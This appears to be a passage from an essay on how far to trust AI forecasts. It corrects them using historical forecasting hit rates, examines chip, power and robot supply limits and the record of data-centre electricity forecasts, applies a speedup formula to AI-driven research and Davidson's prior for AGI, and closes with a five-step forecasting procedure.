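Computing was the one field where Kahn and Wiener's confidence was roughly justified, which is a reason to leave AI forecasts unadjusted. But a forecaster can be right about a trend and wrong about its consequences. Luu gives the example of the futurist Patrick Dixon, who correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them. AI's founders were also far too optimistic. Supporters of the computing comparison can answer that researchers now measure AI's abilities directly, and that most recent forecasting errors were underestimates. This is a good argument for trusting forecasts about software over the next few years, but a weaker one for trusting forecasts about 2040.

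The correction to an AI forecast depends heavily on whether AI is compared with computing or with the other fields. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, and needs the same correction as Kahn and Wiener, who were about equally sure of everything on their list. Albright's hit rate for computing would lower the forecast to 80 per cent, and the combined rate for the other fields would lower it to about 40 per cent.

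Someone who thinks AI partly resembles both groups can mix the rates:

corrected probability = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w)

Here w is the weight on computing. An even split gives 60 per cent, and a weight of three-quarters gives 70.

The correction moves probability from "by 2035" to "later or never", but it does not show how much later. Everything on Kahn and Wiener's list was a claim that something would happen, so their record cannot be used to adjust the confidence of a sceptic who is 90 per cent sure that AI will not do most office work by 2035. In Wise's study of an earlier period, predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, which gives no reason to trust such a sceptic more than someone who predicts change.

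Now suppose the forecaster claims that AI will actually be doing most office work by 2035. That requires a capability step, in which AI becomes good enough, and a physical step, in which companies build enough data centres and power supply. Using the computing rate for capability and the rate for other fields for construction gives:

0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, so that success in one does not change the chance of success in the other. Without that assumption, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent. The maximum is 40 because both steps succeeding cannot be more likely than the less likely step succeeding, and the minimum is 20 because the chance that at least one step fails is at most 80 per cent, the sum of the two chances of failure (20 and 60 per cent).

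The joint probability is probably above 32 per cent, because investors build data centres when AI improves. If the data centres were built only in worlds where the capability also arrived, it would be 40 per cent. Multiplying also counts some failures twice. Many of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts outside computing failed because nobody got the technology to work, and the capability step already covers that kind of failure. If a quarter of those forecasts failed for that reason, the rate at which working technologies get built would be 0.4 ÷ 0.75, or 53 per cent, and the joint probability would rise to 43 per cent.

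None of these numbers is very reliable. Estimating a hit rate of 80 per cent to within five percentage points would take about 250 independent forecasts. Albright had perhaps ten or twenty about computing, and they weren't independent, because they all came from one list and cheap chips helped most of them come true. If there were only ten, the plausible ranges are 49 to 94 per cent for computing and about 31 to 51 per cent for the rest, so the product could be anywhere from 15 to 48 per cent.

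Studying more old forecasts would not remove the problem. According to Open Philanthropy's survey, the organization's own forecasters have advantages that earlier ones lacked, such as training in calibration and knowledge of Tetlock's results, so it is unclear how far old hit rates apply to them. The survey also found very few studies designed well enough to show which methods made forecasts accurate.

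### The slower industries behind AI

AI depends on chips and electricity as well as software, and the supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 but has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. The total can't keep growing faster than sales for long. Over five years, 3.3-fold growth multiplies computing power about 390 times and 2.5-fold growth about 98 times, so using the wrong series would put a forecast off by a factor of four.

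Those rates cannot continue for long without enormous amounts of power. If each year's chips do about 40 per cent more work per joule, roughly the recent rate, the power needed by new chips still grows by nearly 80 per cent a year. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) forecasts that companies will add 43 gigawatts of data centres worldwide in 2027. Four more years of 80 per cent growth would take the yearly addition to about 450 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. The trend in chip sales therefore has to slow by the early 2030s unless chip efficiency improves much faster.

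AI services can grow faster than the power they use. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose only 2.6-fold. A power shortage would therefore slow AI progress but not stop it.

Power plants and grids take longer to build than software. The typical American power project completed in recent years began operating about five years after requesting a grid connection. Some AI companies avoid the wait by putting gas turbines beside their data centres, but turbine makers have long order backlogs. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) calls power grids the real bottleneck, while Ontiveros and his colleagues think the shortage could move to chips. The leading chip maker, Taiwan's TSMC, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume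 production there only at the end of 2024.

Annual installations of industrial robots have grown more slowly still, from about 220,000 in 2014 to about 542,000 in 2024, or roughly 9 per cent a year. This matters little for a forecast that AI will prove theorems, but AI would need a huge number of robots to do most of the world's physical work. Even if perfect software for controlling robots existed tomorrow, doubling the number of machines every eight years would take decades to supply enough of them, so anyone who expects this sooner has to explain why robot production would speed up.

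### Are electricity forecasters repeating the 1960s?

Forecasts of data centre power demand are rising much as the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast for 1980 did. That forecast nearly quadrupled in five years and ended up almost three times too high. In April 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected American data centres to need about 78 gigawatts in 2035. It raised the figure to 106 gigawatts that December and to 194 in July 2026, or about 20 per cent of the country's power (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*).

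Official forecasts are high too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Congress in December 2024 that data centres had used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. Morales reports that the International Energy Agency expects the power demand of AI data centres worldwide to double by 2030 and compares the increase to adding another Great Britain.

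People have previously overestimated how much electricity computers would use. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade, but in 2010 data centres used about 2 per cent. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold while their energy use rose by only about 6 per cent, because companies moved work from inefficient server rooms to large, efficient sites. Some of today's demand may also be counted more than once, since developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project. Such requests are cheap, as were airlines' reservations for supersonic aircraft.

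There is good evidence that the near-term forecasts are sounder than those of the 1960s. The commission counted orders for reactors that nobody had started to build. Ontiveros and his colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in advanced construction at just 40 sites due in 2027, most of them more than half finished. That nearly matches the 25 gigawatts that a sceptical investor guessed for the whole year. Ontiveros and his colleagues sell such data and have an interest in a boom, but a half-built data centre is much harder to exaggerate than an order. The growth has also started to appear in electricity use, which tripled at American data centres between 2014 and 2023.

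Data centres also take one to three years to build, so companies can stop ordering them soon after demand weakens, whereas utilities in 1973 were committed to reactors that would take a decade. The forecast for 2027 is therefore much more reliable than the one for 2035, which depends mostly on sites that nobody has started. An overestimate of power demand would be little evidence about AI's abilities, because better software could make the extra data centres unnecessary.

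### When AI does the research

No technology in the historical record did much of the research needed to improve itself. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so the measured trends already include a weak version of this feedback, but people still decided what to try. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a much stronger version within two to ten years, recursive self-improvement in which AI builds better AI. On that view, slow adoption in the past is a poor guide, because such systems could help with their own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes systems that might learn on the job and solve the problems that normally delay a new technology.

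The overall gain depends on how much of the research AI can speed up:

overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of research work that AI accelerates, and k is how many times faster it does that share. If k is 10, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast when s is 50 per cent, 5.3 times when s is 90 per cent, and 9.2 times when s is 99 per cent. The last few tasks to be accelerated matter most, and some of them, such as large experiments, need chips and power. We can't estimate s for 2030 from the hit rates of 1967 forecasts.

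Current evidence is mixed. AI already writes much of its developers' code, and METR has measured faster progress on software tasks since 2024. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers by leading AI agents in a test of open-ended research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and other tasks. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that coding assistants will bring a year or more of rapid progress, without treating a self-accelerating loop as inevitable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that recursive self-improvement could make his framework wrong, but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

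Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed a starting point in 2021 that ignores how AI is progressing. He treated the search for AGI as a series of trials beginning in 1956, when the field got its name, each with the same unknown chance of success. He set the chance for the first trial by looking at other ambitious research efforts, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. His central value was about 1 in 300 per year, and every failure lowers the estimate a little:

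chance of success within k more trials = k ÷ (299 + n + k)

Here n is the number of failed trials, counting each year without AGI as one. At the end of 2026 n is 70, so the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 per cent.

Far more people now work on AI, and counting calendar years leaves that out, so Davidson also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in total research effort as a trial. For example, if the first such trial has a 1 in 1,300 chance of success, so that 299 in the formula becomes 1,299, and effort has grown by 11 per cent a year since 1956, there have been about 735 failed trials so far. Another ten years at the same pace would give a 5 per cent chance of success, and ten years of 25 per cent growth would give 10 per cent. Davidson's own central estimate, which combined several versions, was about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

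These figures are too low to use as forecasts today because they leave out everything AI has learned to do. They are more useful for judging how strong the other evidence has to be. To raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 per cent to 50 per cent, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 11 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Results from the past few years may well be that strong, but the forecaster has to argue that they are. The method also has the usual difficulty that someone had to decide which research efforts resemble the search for AGI.

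### A procedure for new forecasts

A forecaster can avoid many of the old mistakes by working through five steps.

1. State the claim and the metric. "AI will transform programming by 2030" can hardly fail. A better version is that by 31 December 2030 an AI agent will correctly fix 80 per cent of 500 new software faults from ten named companies, without human help. If the claim needs judgement, name the judge in advance.
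2. Separate capability from deployment. The software test measures capability. A second forecast should give the share of those companies' software changes that they release without human review, and it may need a much later date.
3. Find the driving trend and its limit. For coding agents, the trend might be the length of task they can complete, and the limits might be power for new chips or the shortage of tasks with checkable answers. Estimate when the trend would reach each limit.
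4. Widen the interval in both directions. Someone whose central date is four years away, with a likely range of two to eight years, has allowed for an error of a factor of two. Allowing for a factor of three gives a range of sixteen months to twelve years. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives no finite answer for a trend with three yearly changes or fewer, so a forecast based on AI data since 2024 needs a generous margin.
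5. Record the forecast and score it. Brooks does this every January, but giving probabilities would make his record more informative. One common score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent.
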